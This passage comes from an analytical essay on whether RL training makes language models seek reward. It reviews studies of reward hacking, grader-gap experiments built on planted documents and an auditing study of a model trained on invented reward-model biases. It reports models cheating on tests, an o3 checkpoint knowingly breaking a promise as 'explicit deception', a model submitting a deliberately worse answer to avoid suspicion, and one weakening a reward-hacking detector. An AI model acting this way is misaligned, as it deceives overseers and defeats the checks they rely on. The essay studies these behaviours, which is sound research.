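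The transcripts suggest this happened because the models tended to try the first exploit they thought of and then stop. Sometimes the exploit worked, but at other times they had misunderstood what would earn the reward and didn't reconsider.

### Cheating without other bad behaviour

The two models showed almost no sign of becoming worse in other respects. Their rate of bad answers stayed at around 1% on the standard questions for detecting emergent misalignment. Their answers to questions about their goals, and about whether reward hacking is bad, did not change. An automated audit of GPT-OSS showed no significant difference between the original and trained versions, and results on a benchmark of unethical choices in text games were too noisy to interpret.

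Besides examining what the models said, Yudelson and Ivanov ran six tests from earlier Anthropic research that measure behavior such as sabotage and cooperation with malicious users. Scores were about zero before and after training on every test except one, which measures whether a model will disrupt its own monitoring. Kimi sometimes failed that test after training, but it had sometimes failed it before too.

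Both models became broadly misaligned when Yudelson and Ivanov fine-tuned them on the kind of examples that had produced emergent misalignment in other models. The null results therefore don't mean that the models are incapable of emergent misalignment. These networks can produce a malicious character, but learning to cheat through RL didn't bring it out.

Yudelson and Ivanov then tried to bring one out on purpose by reversing inoculation prompting. Inoculation prompting means telling a model during training that cheating is fine, in the hope that cheating won't teach it anything bad about itself. Partway through training, the researchers instead added a warning that the model must never cheat, but kept rewarding it for cheating. Some versions of the warning described such cheating as one of the clearest signs of a broken, misaligned model.

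The persona selection model, read literally as Bayes' rule, gives a good reason to expect trouble from rewarding a model for cheating straight after an emphatic ban. Many decent characters might exploit a flawed test when nobody has mentioned it, but hardly any would do so just after being forbidden to, so the reward should strongly favour a character who defies instructions.

At first the models followed the warning, and both the reward and the rate of cheating fell. Then both rose again. After about 50 training steps with the warning, the trained model cheated slightly more on the impossible coding problems and otherwise behaved as before, with misalignment scores still near zero. The models never mentioned the warning in the transcripts.

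This result counts against a literal Bayesian reading, though I expect its supporters to reply that a model that has stopped paying attention to a warning isn't defying it. The timing supports this reply, because the models had already learned to cheat when the warning was introduced. A stronger test would give the warning from the first step, before the model had earned any reward by cheating.

The null results also don't rule out models with a milder tendency to game tests, and they may depend on the set-up. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) produced some emergent misalignment, though inconsistently, in an experiment that used GPT-OSS among other models. But null results may be underreported. A reader commenting on Yudelson and Ivanov's post said that several private attempts to produce emergent misalignment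 by teaching reward hacking through RL had failed and were never published.

### A toolkit or a drive?

Yudelson and Ivanov's best guess is that the models learned a wide range of hacking strategies, together with a slight drive to use them instead of attempting tasks honestly. They don't think the models learned a general drive to maximise reward, because they would expect such a drive to produce fairly even gains across all the tests where reward could be gamed. Instead, the models exploited tasks that resembled their training and struggled with many others.

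This is the best case for the habits hypothesis that anyone has made from an RL experiment of this kind, but the step from uneven gains to no general drive is shakier than it looks. Suppose that a model exploits a flaw only if it notices the flaw and is also willing to use it. If the two are independent, then

P(exploits) = P(notices) × P(willing)

In a hypothetical example, training raises a model's willingness to exploit the flaws it notices from 10% to 80% on every task. On a familiar task, where the model notices the flaw 90% of the time, its hacking rate rises from 9% to 72%. On an unfamiliar task, where it notices the flaw 10% of the time, the rate rises from 1% to 8%. Someone looking only at hacking rates would see a large increase on the first task and hardly any on the second, even though willingness rose equally on both.

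The maze task partly answers this objection. Models had to look for the flaw to notice it, and a model strongly driven to seek reward would have had a reason to look. The models succeeded when they did look, so lack of skill can't be the whole explanation. But Yudelson and Ivanov mention that their training included a slight penalty for long outputs, which may have discouraged exploration. A model that did seek reward, and had learned that long outputs reduce it, might also stop early. The penalty was small, so I doubt that it explains all of the models' lack of effort, though nobody has checked.

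Yudelson and Ivanov acknowledge other weaknesses. Nearly all of their training tasks involved software engineering, and the models cheated much more on software tasks than on others, so the unevenness may just reflect tricks that only work on software. The training may also have been too short or badly tuned. Kimi was harder to train than GPT-OSS and never discovered any cheats on one group of training tasks. GPT-OSS began to produce random tokens in a small fraction of its outputs near the end of its run. Yudelson and Ivanov discarded that part of the run but worry that the underlying problem may have affected earlier checkpoints. They can't rule out that a longer or better run would have produced a more consistent reward-seeker, and they say their result is almost no evidence against RL leading to dangerous goals in future models.

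The context-switching hypothesis also fits this uneven transfer. Distinguishing it from habits would require tasks that look like the training tasks but need a different cheat, and tasks that look quite different but allow a familiar one. Yudelson and Ivanov's tests don't fall clearly into these two groups. The failure to cheat on a task that closely resembled training is some evidence against context-switching, since the setting should have triggered the cheating character, but the model may have been unable to find the flaw. Cheating also rose on the non-coding tasks from the 2025 study, so what the models learned wasn't limited to software.

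I think a set of learned tricks alone can't explain the results, given the unanticipated cheats in the processor task. The results fit well with a set of tricks plus a modest willingness to use them, but poorly with a strong, general aim at reward, at least for these two models after this much training.

### Separating ability from willingness

A comparison in *Investigating reward hacking*, by the research group EleutherAI, lets us estimate the formula's two factors separately. The group built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploitable flaw, fine-tuned models on examples of 13 types, and tested them on the other 13. Some tests explicitly asked the model to look for exploits, and others didn't.

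When asked to look for exploits, GPT-OSS 20b and Qwen 3 32B each found about 35% of them. Without being asked, GPT-OSS still used about 25% of the exploits, while Qwen used less than 5%. If we treat the 35% as a measure of ability, GPT-OSS used roughly 70% of the exploits it could find unprompted, and Qwen used fewer than 15%. This estimate is crude, because asking a model to look for exploits probably also makes it search harder, but a difference that large is hard to attribute to skill. With a few exceptions, fine-tuning made the models more reliable at exploits they could already find when prompted.

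EleutherAI had earlier tried to teach smaller Qwen 3 models to hack through RL alone. The models learned very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. EleutherAI suspects the same cause here, that Qwen's propensity to exploit changes slowly. This slowness can't be a fixed property of the model family, though, because Khalifa and colleagues got Qwen3-8B to cheat heavily once it had imitated a small number of cheating examples.

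GPT-OSS, one of the two models in the Yudelson and Ivanov study, belongs to a family that learns to hack unusually easily, so the study's results may not generalise far to other models. A model that generalises cheating after a few hundred examples may already have been prone to it, in which case the new training amplified an existing tendency rather than creating one. That tendency could have come from pretraining, which would support the persona hypothesis, but it could just as easily have come from earlier RL during OpenAI's own post-training.

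### How much current models cheat

There is some direct evidence that RL increases cheating in models outside these experiments. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* compares two sibling models from DeepSeek, V3 and R1-Zero, on identical tasks. R1-Zero, which had the RL post-training under study, hacked substantially more often.

More RL doesn't necessarily mean more cheating, however. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports how often agents running on 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, while Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives the rest of the range. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in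 4.1% of runs, four open-weight models in 16.6% to 44.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

The confidence intervals are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), so small differences in rank mean little, but the difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is meaningful. Models from the same developer can also differ greatly, as Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash do, which suggests that the details of training matter a lot. Even the models with the lowest rates could be seeking reward, since a reward-seeker would also behave well if it expected its cheating to be caught and marked down.

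High rates are also hard to interpret. In one scenario Faisal describes, an agent assigned to free up space in a shared store of software builds deleted a large file that another team was still using. Gray Swan counts this as reward hacking, and anyone considering using the agent would want to know about it, but the agent could have deleted the file without thinking about a grader.

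## Does the model's behaviour follow what it believes the grader rewards?

An agent's record of cheating doesn't show whether it had a grader in mind. A more direct test is to change what a model believes about its grader, keep everything else the same, and see whether the model behaves differently. Højmark and colleagues did this by training models on invented documents, which takes a lot of work. Reading what a model writes about graders in its reasoning, or stating in the prompt what the grader rewards, would take much less work, but both methods turn out to be unreliable.

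### The trouble with stated reasoning

Højmark and colleagues report that, on some tests, the two o3 checkpoints aimed their final action at a grader in roughly 40% of transcripts but wrote about satisfying one in only 30% to 32%. These labels come from another language model, which the researchers consider a noisy judge. Even so, the checkpoints probably took graders into account in some transcripts without writing about it.

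Reasoning about oversight can also increase without much change in the model's behaviour. In one test from OpenAI's metagaming study, a model answers a survey in private and then has to give a safety board a copy, which it can falsify. Over the o3 training run, the model speculated more and more about hidden checks and rewards, but its rate of misaligned actions ended about where it began. It also increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" to refer to oversight, which the researchers noticed only after a lot of manual reading.

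A drop in written metagaming after safety training is hard to interpret. In a test about falsifying logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% of transcripts at the late checkpoint to 2.7% in the released o3, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya, who ran the study, can't yet tell whether the model acquired better reasons for behaving well or stopped writing down its old ones.

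Some evidence of unspoken grader awareness comes from models' internal activity. Højmark and colleagues cite two of Anthropic's system cards, which describe the company's tests of its models. For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of its internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled RL episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. In Claude Fable 5, probes could distinguish easier-to-exploit environments from harder ones, and this internal distinction grew over training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's representation of graders, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

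The Fable 5 result is more informative than the other because it shows that the representation affects what the model does. But most of the behaviours that changed involved style and presentation. Højmark and colleagues also point out that these findings are about awareness, which isn't the same as reward-seeking.

Stating in the prompt what the grader rewards creates a different problem, because a capable model may not believe it. *A Toy Environment for Exploring Reasoning About Reward* (2026) describes a test in which the prompt hints that an odd number will earn a reward, contrary to the direct instruction. The late o3 checkpoint followed such hints more often than the early one. The late checkpoint sometimes did so even when the prompt warned that humans would review the reasoning of any run that exploited the hint, because it had decided the warning was a bluff.

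A model may also suspect that a stated preference is a trap. In two of Højmark and colleagues' comparisons, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 leaned towards the grader's stated preference by 19 and 40 percentage points. When they added one short line suggesting that the task had a hidden purpose, the model leaned slightly the other way in both. A measure that changes sign after such a small edit can't show whether training has made a model more reward-seeking.

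### Two copies with opposite beliefs

The document method teaches the model a claim through training rather than through the prompt. It begins with a description of a world in which the claim is true. For example, the claim might be that OpenAI's automatic code grader gives list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, higher marks than for-loops, which do the same job in several lines. A language model breaks the description into facts and expands them into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, textbooks and internal memos. The researchers then train the model they are testing to predict this text, as in pretraining. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never show an AI acting on it, because the model might then imitate that AI.

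If the model now writes more comprehensions, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like whatever graders reward and be trying to please the users. Højmark and colleagues call this inference belief transfer, and it spoiled the first version of their experiment. They trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about an EU law that favours comprehensions. The model reasoned that leadership must want to comply with the law, and wrote comprehensions. Models changed their behaviour by roughly the same amount whichever authority the documents named, so the researchers couldn't tell from the test whom each model was trying to please.

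The solution was to give two authorities opposite preferences. One copy of the model learns that the grader G prefers some feature f, such as comprehensions, while a rival authority D prefers the alternative. A second copy learns the reverse. If R is the share of a copy's outputs that have feature f, then

grader gap = R(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − R(G prefers not-f, D prefers f)

The gap is 100 percentage points for a model that always follows the grader, −100 for one that always follows the rival, and zero for one that ignores both.

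Both copies read the same amount of text in favour of each style, with the names swapped. If reading about comprehensions just makes a model more likely to write them, that should happen in both copies and cancel out when they are compared. This answers most of the worry raised by Stampe's tennis player, whose belief about a bad serve causes one even though the player doesn't want it. Some of the worry remains, because a model might remember a claim about a grader better than the same claim about EU law.

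### Keeping a promise

In the promise test, the job requires a certain editing tool, and the model can get administrator rights for the tool only by promising a supervisor never to use it. One copy of each o3 checkpoint had read that the grader rewards finishing at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other copy had read the opposite. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise, in about 300 runs per condition.

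| o3 checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Højmark and colleagues use log-odds for most of their comparisons, replacing each rate R with log(R / (1 − R)) before subtracting, because percentage points can understate a change when a rate is already close to 0% or 100%. The conclusion here is the same with either measure. Believing that the grader rewards completion rather than honesty multiplies the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and about 68 at the late one.

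Before it read any documents, the late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate, so documents saying that the grader rewards completion and leadership demands honesty changed almost nothing. Documents saying that the grader rewards honesty and leadership wants the job done lowered the rate to 9%. Perhaps the late checkpoint had assumed all along that graders reward completion, which would be a reasonable guess after so much training on tasks scored by tests. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much text about honesty simply primed the model to consider it.

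In one transcript, the late checkpoint writes that leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It considers admitting that it can't do the task, and whether the grader would pass that answer. It concludes that the tests would fail, labels its own plan "explicit deception", and carries it out. The researchers chose this transcript for its clarity, and much of the reasoning they saw was longer and harder to follow.

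The pattern also appeared in the test about falsifying logs, where the model is penalised unless it misreports figures to a regulator. Beliefs about the grader had little effect on the early checkpoint's behaviour but a large effect on the late one's. The effect therefore isn't limited to promises, though in both tests honesty conflicts with getting a job done, and the documents described the same kind of conflict.

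### Quotation marks and for-loops

Most of the evidence comes from coding style choices where a model has little reason to favour either option unless somebody else does. Højmark and colleagues used comprehensions or for-loops, single or double quotation marks, and two ways of handling errors. The other authorities, besides the grader, were the worldwide community of developers who use AI coding tools, OpenAI's leadership, and the invented EU law, which served as a control because a model would be unlikely to think of it while programming. To cover three style choices, six pairs of authorities and two directions, the team trained 36 copies of each of four checkpoints from the o3 run.

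Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the first and last checkpoints against all three rival authorities. The estimated probability of growth rounded to 100% for each. When the documents set two of the rivals against each other, the gap changed comparatively little. If the later checkpoints had only become better at absorbing documents, they should have followed every authority more closely.

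The gap did not grow consistently across tests. On 133 ordinary programming exercises, the probability that it had grown was only 60% to 81%, depending on the rival. On coding tasks that came with an ethical dilemma, the gap between the grader and users had more likely shrunk, and the researchers don't know why. Growth was clearest on short Python questions and in the promise test, where the researchers also scored the style of the code. Højmark and colleagues added ten of the other tests, which involved conflicts over matters such as oversight or sabotage, because they expected ambiguous situations to make a model think more about grading. The evidence is therefore weaker for the kind of programming people mostly ask models to do.

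The late checkpoint also recalled the documents more often. Among the fifth of transcripts with the longest reasoning on those ten tests, the share that mentioned the documents' claims rose from roughly 1% at the early checkpoint to 11% at the late one. Højmark and colleagues accept that this explains part of the growth in the gap. The average gap still grew when they counted only transcripts that recalled the claims correctly, but at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's transcripts on each test met that condition. It is hard to say how much the gap would have grown if both checkpoints had recalled the claims equally well.

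In their reasoning, the models also mentioned the grader's preferences far more often than anyone else's. They almost never mentioned those of users, leadership or EU law, although they could usually state them when asked. So in many runs the model may have thought only about the grader, or about none of them, rather than weighing the grader against the user and picking the grader. Counting only transcripts with correct recall doesn't solve this, because a transcript passed if the model recalled either authority's preference.

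However, this imbalance is some evidence of a desire in the functionalist sense. The o3 checkpoints had read equal amounts about each authority in a pair, but they thought mainly of the grader's wishes while they worked.

### Models with a known aim

Nobody knows in advance whom o3 is trying to please, so Højmark and colleagues also tested the method on models whose aims they had chosen. They prompted GPT-OSS 120b to act for the grader, for users or for OpenAI's leadership in tasks where their preferences conflicted, and kept the runs in which it did so. They had the reasoning rewritten to present pleasing that authority as the model's own wish, then trained a separate copy of the model on each authority's runs. On short Python tasks, every copy's gaps favoured the authority it had been trained to please. For comprehensions, the copy trained to please the grader favoured the grader over users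 by 81 points.

The user-pleaser did worse. On the other three sets of tasks, its average gap against the grader was slightly in the grader's favour. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the training rather than the method, because GPT-OSS already leaned towards the grader before the training and the user-pleaser had moved towards users on all four sets. That is plausible, but it also means the method is better at detecting a change in a model than at establishing whom the model favours overall.

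The team then tested two reward hackers that the AI safety organisation Redwood Research had trained with RL on coding tasks, starting from the same two open-weight models that Yudelson and Ivanov used. Averaged over the three rivals, GPT-OSS's grader gap on comprehensions was 33 points before it learned to hack and 86 afterwards. Kimi K2.5's rose from 2 points to 15. Redwood had separately formed the impression that GPT-OSS responded more strongly to the training.

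The documents never mentioned the exploits these models had learned, so a set of tricks for passing tests doesn't explain why GPT-OSS became so much more responsive to claims about for-loops. Kimi's result is more compatible with the habits hypothesis, since a model that cheats regularly but hardly follows the documents may have learned little beyond the cheating. But the documents described OpenAI's grader, and Kimi comes from another company, so it may have had less reason to think they applied to it.

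The GPT-OSS result seems to conflict with Yudelson and Ivanov's conclusion that their hackers had no general drive to maximise reward, but the two kinds of test demand different things. A model can learn what earns a reward by reading the documents, whereas in the maze task it had to go and find this out, and usually didn't try very hard. A model could readily act on what it already knows about a grader but make little effort to learn more, though this would be odd if it badly wanted reward.

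### A goal, or an eager character?

These results are strong evidence that the late o3 checkpoint has more than a set of fixed tricks. Its behaviour changed with information it had learned from documents, even on matters as arbitrary as quotation marks, and it hadn't practised the new behaviour for reward. But nobody has run the equivalent of spoiling the rat's food, so we don't yet know whether reward is a goal for the model.

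In *Models May Behave Differently in Graded Episodes* (2026), the pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist distinguishes reflexes instilled by reward from a flexible pursuit of reward. Nostalgebraist accepts that models adapt to what they believe a grader wants, but sees the everyday faults of coding assistants as reflexes. For instance, Claude Opus agrees that a user dislikes having unfinished work presented as a success, then continues to present it that way. If it were flexibly trying to satisfy whoever judges its work, knowing this should have changed its behaviour.

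GPT-OSS showed something similar after learning to hack. Højmark and colleagues trained it on documents that said which coding style users prefer, then asked it about that preference in an ordinary chat. In 23 of 96 cases it gave no usable answer, typically because it had tried to consult a code repository, the web or another unavailable source. This looks more like a habit left over from coding tasks than searching for information about the grader, as they describe it, because the model already had the answer and there was nothing to search. This was the same model whose grader gap had reached 86 points.

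The experiments can't separate a new goal from a trained character, as the team's own checks show. The grader-pleaser with the 81-point gap is a persona because the researchers prompted an existing model to play the part and then trained it to keep playing it. The starting model already leaned towards pleasing graders, perhaps because of earlier RL, so this case doesn't prove that pretraining alone could supply such a character. The leadership-pleaser is a better example, because RL had presumably never rewarded GPT-OSS for pleasing OpenAI's executives. After fairly little imitation training, it wrote that it wanted to produce code that would make Sam Altman proud, and its behaviour followed what it had read about leadership's preferences about for-loops.

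So a large gap hardly changes the odds between an eager-to-please character and an aim at reward that belongs to no character.

A comment on the forum version of *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* hints at the character explanation. The commenter describes an o3 model that often goes to great lengths to find a reading on which its developers actually wanted the misaligned action, and wonders whether this explains why no malicious persona appeared. Someone who wants to do right by the people in charge, and treats their grades as a guide to what they want, might reason this way. A pure reward-maximiser would have less need of an excuse. Still, RL may have reinforced the excuses simply because they tended to come before high-scoring actions.

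The documents gave opposing preferences and stated outright that leadership wanted something else, which should have ruled out that explanation. But this works only if the model recalls leadership's preferences, and it seldom mentioned them.

The graders in these tests also rewarded little that an eager character would refuse to do. Changing quotation marks is trivial, and plenty of ambitious people would break a promise to a supervisor to finish a job. Falsifying a report to a regulator is more serious, and a conscientious exam candidate would be unlikely to do it, though a yes-man might.

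The gap is also a relative measure. It shows that the grader influences the model more than a particular rival does on a particular kind of task, so the grader's influence can look large just because the rival has little. The "users" in the documents were a worldwide community with views on Python style, so a model could ignore them and still care a lot about the person it was talking to. Højmark and colleagues also didn't test every authority that might matter. They mention that OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave, might influence a model more than the grader does.

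Training on thousands of invented documents may change more than the intended belief, and the team didn't broadly compare the models before and after. They searched about 80,000 transcripts for signs that a model suspected the claims had been planted. After checking the flagged cases by hand, they found one real case, in which a reward-hacking model wondered whether the information about grading was a red herring. The search could only catch doubts that a model wrote down, and later models may be harder to fool.

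The evidence that reward-seeking grew during training comes from a single RL run, at checkpoints that had received no safety training. The lean towards the grader isn't confined to such checkpoints, though. The released GPT-OSS 120b had a 33-point gap before anyone taught it to hack. Safety training does seem to reduce the behaviour, since the released o3 followed the hints about reward less often than the late checkpoint did in the odd-number tests of *A Toy Environment for Exploring Reasoning About Reward*. The post expresses confidence that safety training didn't completely undo the tendency, and says the biggest open question is how much of it was undone and how much was merely masked.

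## Is reward itself the object of the goal?

Suppose an agent keeps editing a program until every test passes, and its reasoning shows that it was thinking about the tests throughout. It might have wanted to finish the job, get a high score, win the grader's approval, receive the reward that drives training, or be the kind of model that its developers keep. In ordinary training, all these aims can lead to the same edits. The grader gap that Højmark and colleagues measured is evidence that the model doesn't only want to finish the job, but any of the other aims could produce that gap.

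The answer affects how easily the goal could have come from a character learned in pretraining, because the pretraining text contains far more characters who want an examiner's approval than characters who want a number inside a training algorithm to go up.

### Aims that produce the same scores

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) argues that anyone who finds reward-seeking plausible should also find several neighbouring aims plausible. The argument rests on a causal chain. The model's actions determine its test results and other scores, which determine the reward. The reward determines how strongly training reinforces those actions. Reinforcement and the developers' own checks then determine which tendencies survive into the model that people use.

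A fitness-seeker wants the end of this chain, or something close to it, for its own sake. A model that skilfully pursued any of these late links would score about as well as one that pursued reward, so high scores alone are no reason to think a model is pursuing reward rather than another late link. Rote tricks, such as hard-coding the answer to a faulty test, come too early in the chain to count as fitness-seeking.

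The term comes from Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. They call a pattern of computation an X-seeker if it favours actions that it believes will lead to X. Like Dennett, they mean this as a description of behaviour, and they don't claim that the network contains anything shaped like a motive. To find out what X is, researchers need situations in which two candidates recommend different actions. The table gives some, mostly from these two posts and from Woodruff and Mallen (2026), in *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?*

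| Two possible aims | A case that separates them | What a model with each aim would do |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing the task, or a high score | A test is wrong, so correct code fails it | Leave the code correct, or satisfy the faulty test |
| A high recorded score, or the reward used in training | A bug lets the model raise the training reward while the recorded score stays low | Ignore the bug, or use it |
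| The grader's approval, or the reward used in training | The model knows it will get full reward whatever the grader thinks | Keep trying to impress the grader, or stop bothering |
| Reward on the whole episode, or return on the current action | An action earns points now but costs slightly more points later | Wait for the larger total, or take the points now |
| Reward on this episode, or reward for every copy of the model | The model earns reward for admitting an earlier cheat, and the admission would help developers prevent more | Admit it, or keep quiet |
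| Reward on this episode, or being kept by the developers | Developers credibly offer high reward for bad behaviour that will lead them to retrain the model | Take the reward, or decline it |
| The grader's approval, or helping a user who supposedly wants whatever scores well | The user makes it clear that they don't want what the grader rewards | Follow the grader, or follow the user |

An episode here is a set of actions that share a reward, which may not match a single conversation. If developers train a model to confess to cheating and reward the confession separately, the confession belongs to a new episode. A model that sought only the current episode's reward would then confess to its earlier cheating. It would also report another copy of itself if reporting were rewarded.

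The difference between an episode and an action needs a formula. In basic RL, the algorithm reinforces an action at time t in proportion to its return, which is the sum of the rewards that follow, with later ones discounted:

G(t) = r(t) + γ r(t+1) + γ² r(t+2) + …

Developers usually give a language model a single reward at the end, so all of its actions have the same return and the two aims coincide. They can separate when rewards arrive at several points. Say that γ is 0.9 and the model can have 10 points now, or nothing now and 11 points at the next step. Waiting gives the larger total, but its return is only 0.9 × 11 = 9.9, so a model seeking return on the current action would take the 10. (Redwood Research considers "reward on the episode" ill-defined in such cases. Here it means the plain total.)

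Return on a single action would be an unusually good candidate for a goal with new content, because it is hard to think of anyone in the pretraining text who has such a goal. A character normally wants the same things from one sentence to the next, whereas a model with this goal would, in effect, work for a different beneficiary at every step.

Woodruff and Mallen estimate how widely a near-future model would care about reward if it wanted reward for its own sake. They give a 55% chance that it would care only about the current episode, a 25% chance that it would care more widely and hide this in training to protect the aim, and a 20% chance that it would care more widely but not hide it. These are tentative guesses based on little evidence. One piece of evidence for a wider aim is a transcript in which a model trained to reward-hack weakened a tool for detecting reward hacking, even though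 nobody was going to use the tool on that episode. One piece of evidence for a narrower aim is that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes expresses concern about a conversation ending, which suggests that it partly identifies with the single conversation.

Real models probably won't fit neatly into any of these categories. Redwood Research expects blurred boundaries and mixed motives, and its later post *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) describes current models' misbehaviour as still somewhat incoherent, though increasingly like fitness-seeking. Mallen and Shlegeris also describe a "kludge", a collection of separate motives that together earn as much reward as the single goal of getting reward would. If developers only ever used a handful of grader types, one motive for each would be enough.

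### What o3 treated as a reward

The number-choosing test in *A Toy Environment for Exploring Reasoning About Reward* gives some evidence about the object of the goal, because the researchers varied the label on the hint. The late o3 checkpoint followed the hint when it was labeled "reward". During training, o3 also became more likely to follow hints labeled "score" or "grade". It did not follow hints labeled "cost", "loss" or "evaluation".

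These results make it unlikely that the model was just acting on whatever clue stood out in the prompt. They also suggest that its aim, if it had one, was broader than the technical quantity called reward. "A good mark" covers all three of the labels that worked, and a pretrained character could easily have that aim.

The late checkpoint also made an effort to get a good mark. When the researchers wrote the hint in a notoriously unreadable programming language, the checkpoint deciphered it by reasoning alone and then followed it.

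The researchers also tested the misguided helper explanation, in which the model is an assistant that supposes people want whatever scores well. They told the model with increasing emphasis that following the hint was misaligned and that they didn't want it. The late checkpoint still followed the hint some of the time, which would be strong evidence against this explanation if the model had believed what it read. But Bronson Schoen, commenting under the post, reports that the model often talked itself into misaligned actions by reasoning at length that the developer wanted to see whether it was "cunning" enough. A helper that believed this could follow the hint in order to help.

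Another example comes from the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which Højmark and colleagues cite. In one case the model had obtained the correct answers without permission, and it deliberately handed in a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A model that wanted only the highest possible score would have handed in the perfect solution. A model that wanted approval, or wanted to be kept, would have had a reason to hold back, but so would a model that wanted reward and expected a suspicious result to lose it.

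### An end or a means?

Whether a model wants any of these things as an end or as a means matters most for safety when graders lose their power. A model that pleases graders to protect some other aim has no reason to continue once they can no longer affect that aim. A model that values approval for its own sake may behave oddly when there is nobody to please, but it has no hidden aim to pursue instead.

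Schoen writes that a common reaction to the o3 transcripts was that the model was "just a reward-on-the-episode seeker" and therefore less worrying, but Schoen concludes that "we can't tell what it is". The traditional way to find out would be what Redwood Research calls an honest test, which requires the model to believe what developers tell it. They truthfully offer it control of its own training inside an isolated system and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum, even though this will count against it.

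The late o3 checkpoint was very poorly suited to such a test. According to Schoen, nearly any interaction with it set off extremely long reasoning about what was really going on, especially if reward came up. The model would consider what the testers wanted it to think, then what they wanted it to think they wanted, and so on through several layers. The resulting text could be interpreted in almost any way. Asking the model about its motives therefore couldn't settle the matter, because the question prompted more reasoning about what the questioner wanted.

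Two transcripts that Højmark and colleagues selected show why a model's plain statement would be weak evidence of its goal. In one, a model names evaluators and graders as its ultimate priority, above the user's instructions. In the other, a model says it should side with users because graders will reward that. Someone who saw only the second model's choice would conclude that it cared about users.

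Another commenter thinks the number-choosing test is already close to an honest test. A model with a hidden long-term plan, or one that wanted its developers to keep it, would be foolish to expose itself for such a small reward, so following the hint suggests a model that wants reward now. Schoen replies that the checkpoint had received no safety training, so nothing had yet taught it that looking misaligned could have bad consequences for it. It also often reasoned that nobody would catch it, or that the developers intended the exploit. Schoen also says the model could have judged, probably correctly, that cheating in a toy test wouldn't prompt anyone to retrain it in a way that mattered.

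Schoen adds that a model could begin by seeking reward as a means to power and then come to rely on reward-seeking so heavily that it rarely thinks about power. A complete and accurate record of its reasoning would then not show the original aim. Schoen doesn't believe that this model was coherently pursuing a hidden long-term goal, because it wasn't capable of long tasks. Still, these replies greatly weaken the commenter's argument. A model seeking immediate reward is somewhat more likely to follow the hint than one seeking to be kept, but perhaps not by much.

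*11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* (2026), a post from the team behind the grader-gap experiments, proposes a better experiment. It would change the model's beliefs about whether graders have any power over its long-term goals, instead of its beliefs about what they prefer. If the model stopped trying to please graders when it learned they had no such power, it had presumably been pleasing them as a means to those goals. If it carried on, approval may be an end for it, or pleasing graders may have become a habit.

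This is fairly close to spoiling the rat's food, since it removes the benefit of approval without changing what the model knows about the grader's preferences. But it would be difficult to do cleanly. The team once used invented documents to teach Kimi K2.5 that scoring too highly on a test would lead to "unlearning", a procedure that removes abilities, to see whether it would underperform to avoid this. Instead, the model sometimes concluded that the unlearning had already happened, and did badly on purpose because it believed it was no longer able to do well.

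The same post says that current reward-seeking is probably better understood as an end, with models trying to please the grader without ulterior motives. It also says that all of the team's results fit both readings, so the first claim is a judgement about current models that no experiment has yet tested.

### A model taught to please reward models

The aims of o3 are hard to establish, so it helps to look at a model whose aim researchers chose. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues built one from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. (Samuel Marks also co-wrote *The Persona Selection Model*.) They wanted it to do whatever it believed reward models rate highly, even when it knew that users wouldn't like the result.

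The team invented 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as giving recipes higher marks for containing chocolate, even when it doesn't belong. Another language model wrote about 520,000 documents on a fictional Oxford study that discovered these biases. The documents stressed that the biases did not reflect what users want. Training Haiku on the documents taught it their contents but hardly changed its behaviour.

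The researchers then trained Haiku to exploit 47 of the biases and held back the other five. They first trained it to imitate about 74,000 replies, many of which exploited the biases, and then ran 100 steps of RL with a simulated reward model that actually had the 47 biases. They removed every imitation example in which one of the five held-back biases could have applied. One of the five was a supposed tendency to favor poems followed by extra rhymes about the task of writing the poem.

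The table shows how often the model exploited a bias when it could. The rates start above zero because some recipes contain chocolate anyway.

| Stage | 47 trained biases | 5 held-back biases |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23% | 17% |
| After the documents | 21% | 20% |
| After imitation | 33% | 34% |
| After RL | 37% | 45% |

The model began to exploit biases that it had read about but never practised exploiting. When the researchers left out the documents about these biases and kept the rest of the training, the model exploited them much less. A general tendency to add odd flourishes would not have depended on the documents, so the model was evidently using what it had read.

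A second test used biases that weren't in the documents. The model received several news articles, one of which reported that reward models had a new quirk, such as a fondness for the word "riveting". It then answered a question about a different article. In control versions, the article about the quirk attributed it to others, such as mathematicians or academic reviewers. The original Haiku showed almost no difference between the two versions, but the trained model copied the quirk more often when it belonged to reward models. The controls make it unlikely that training had simply made the model suggestible.

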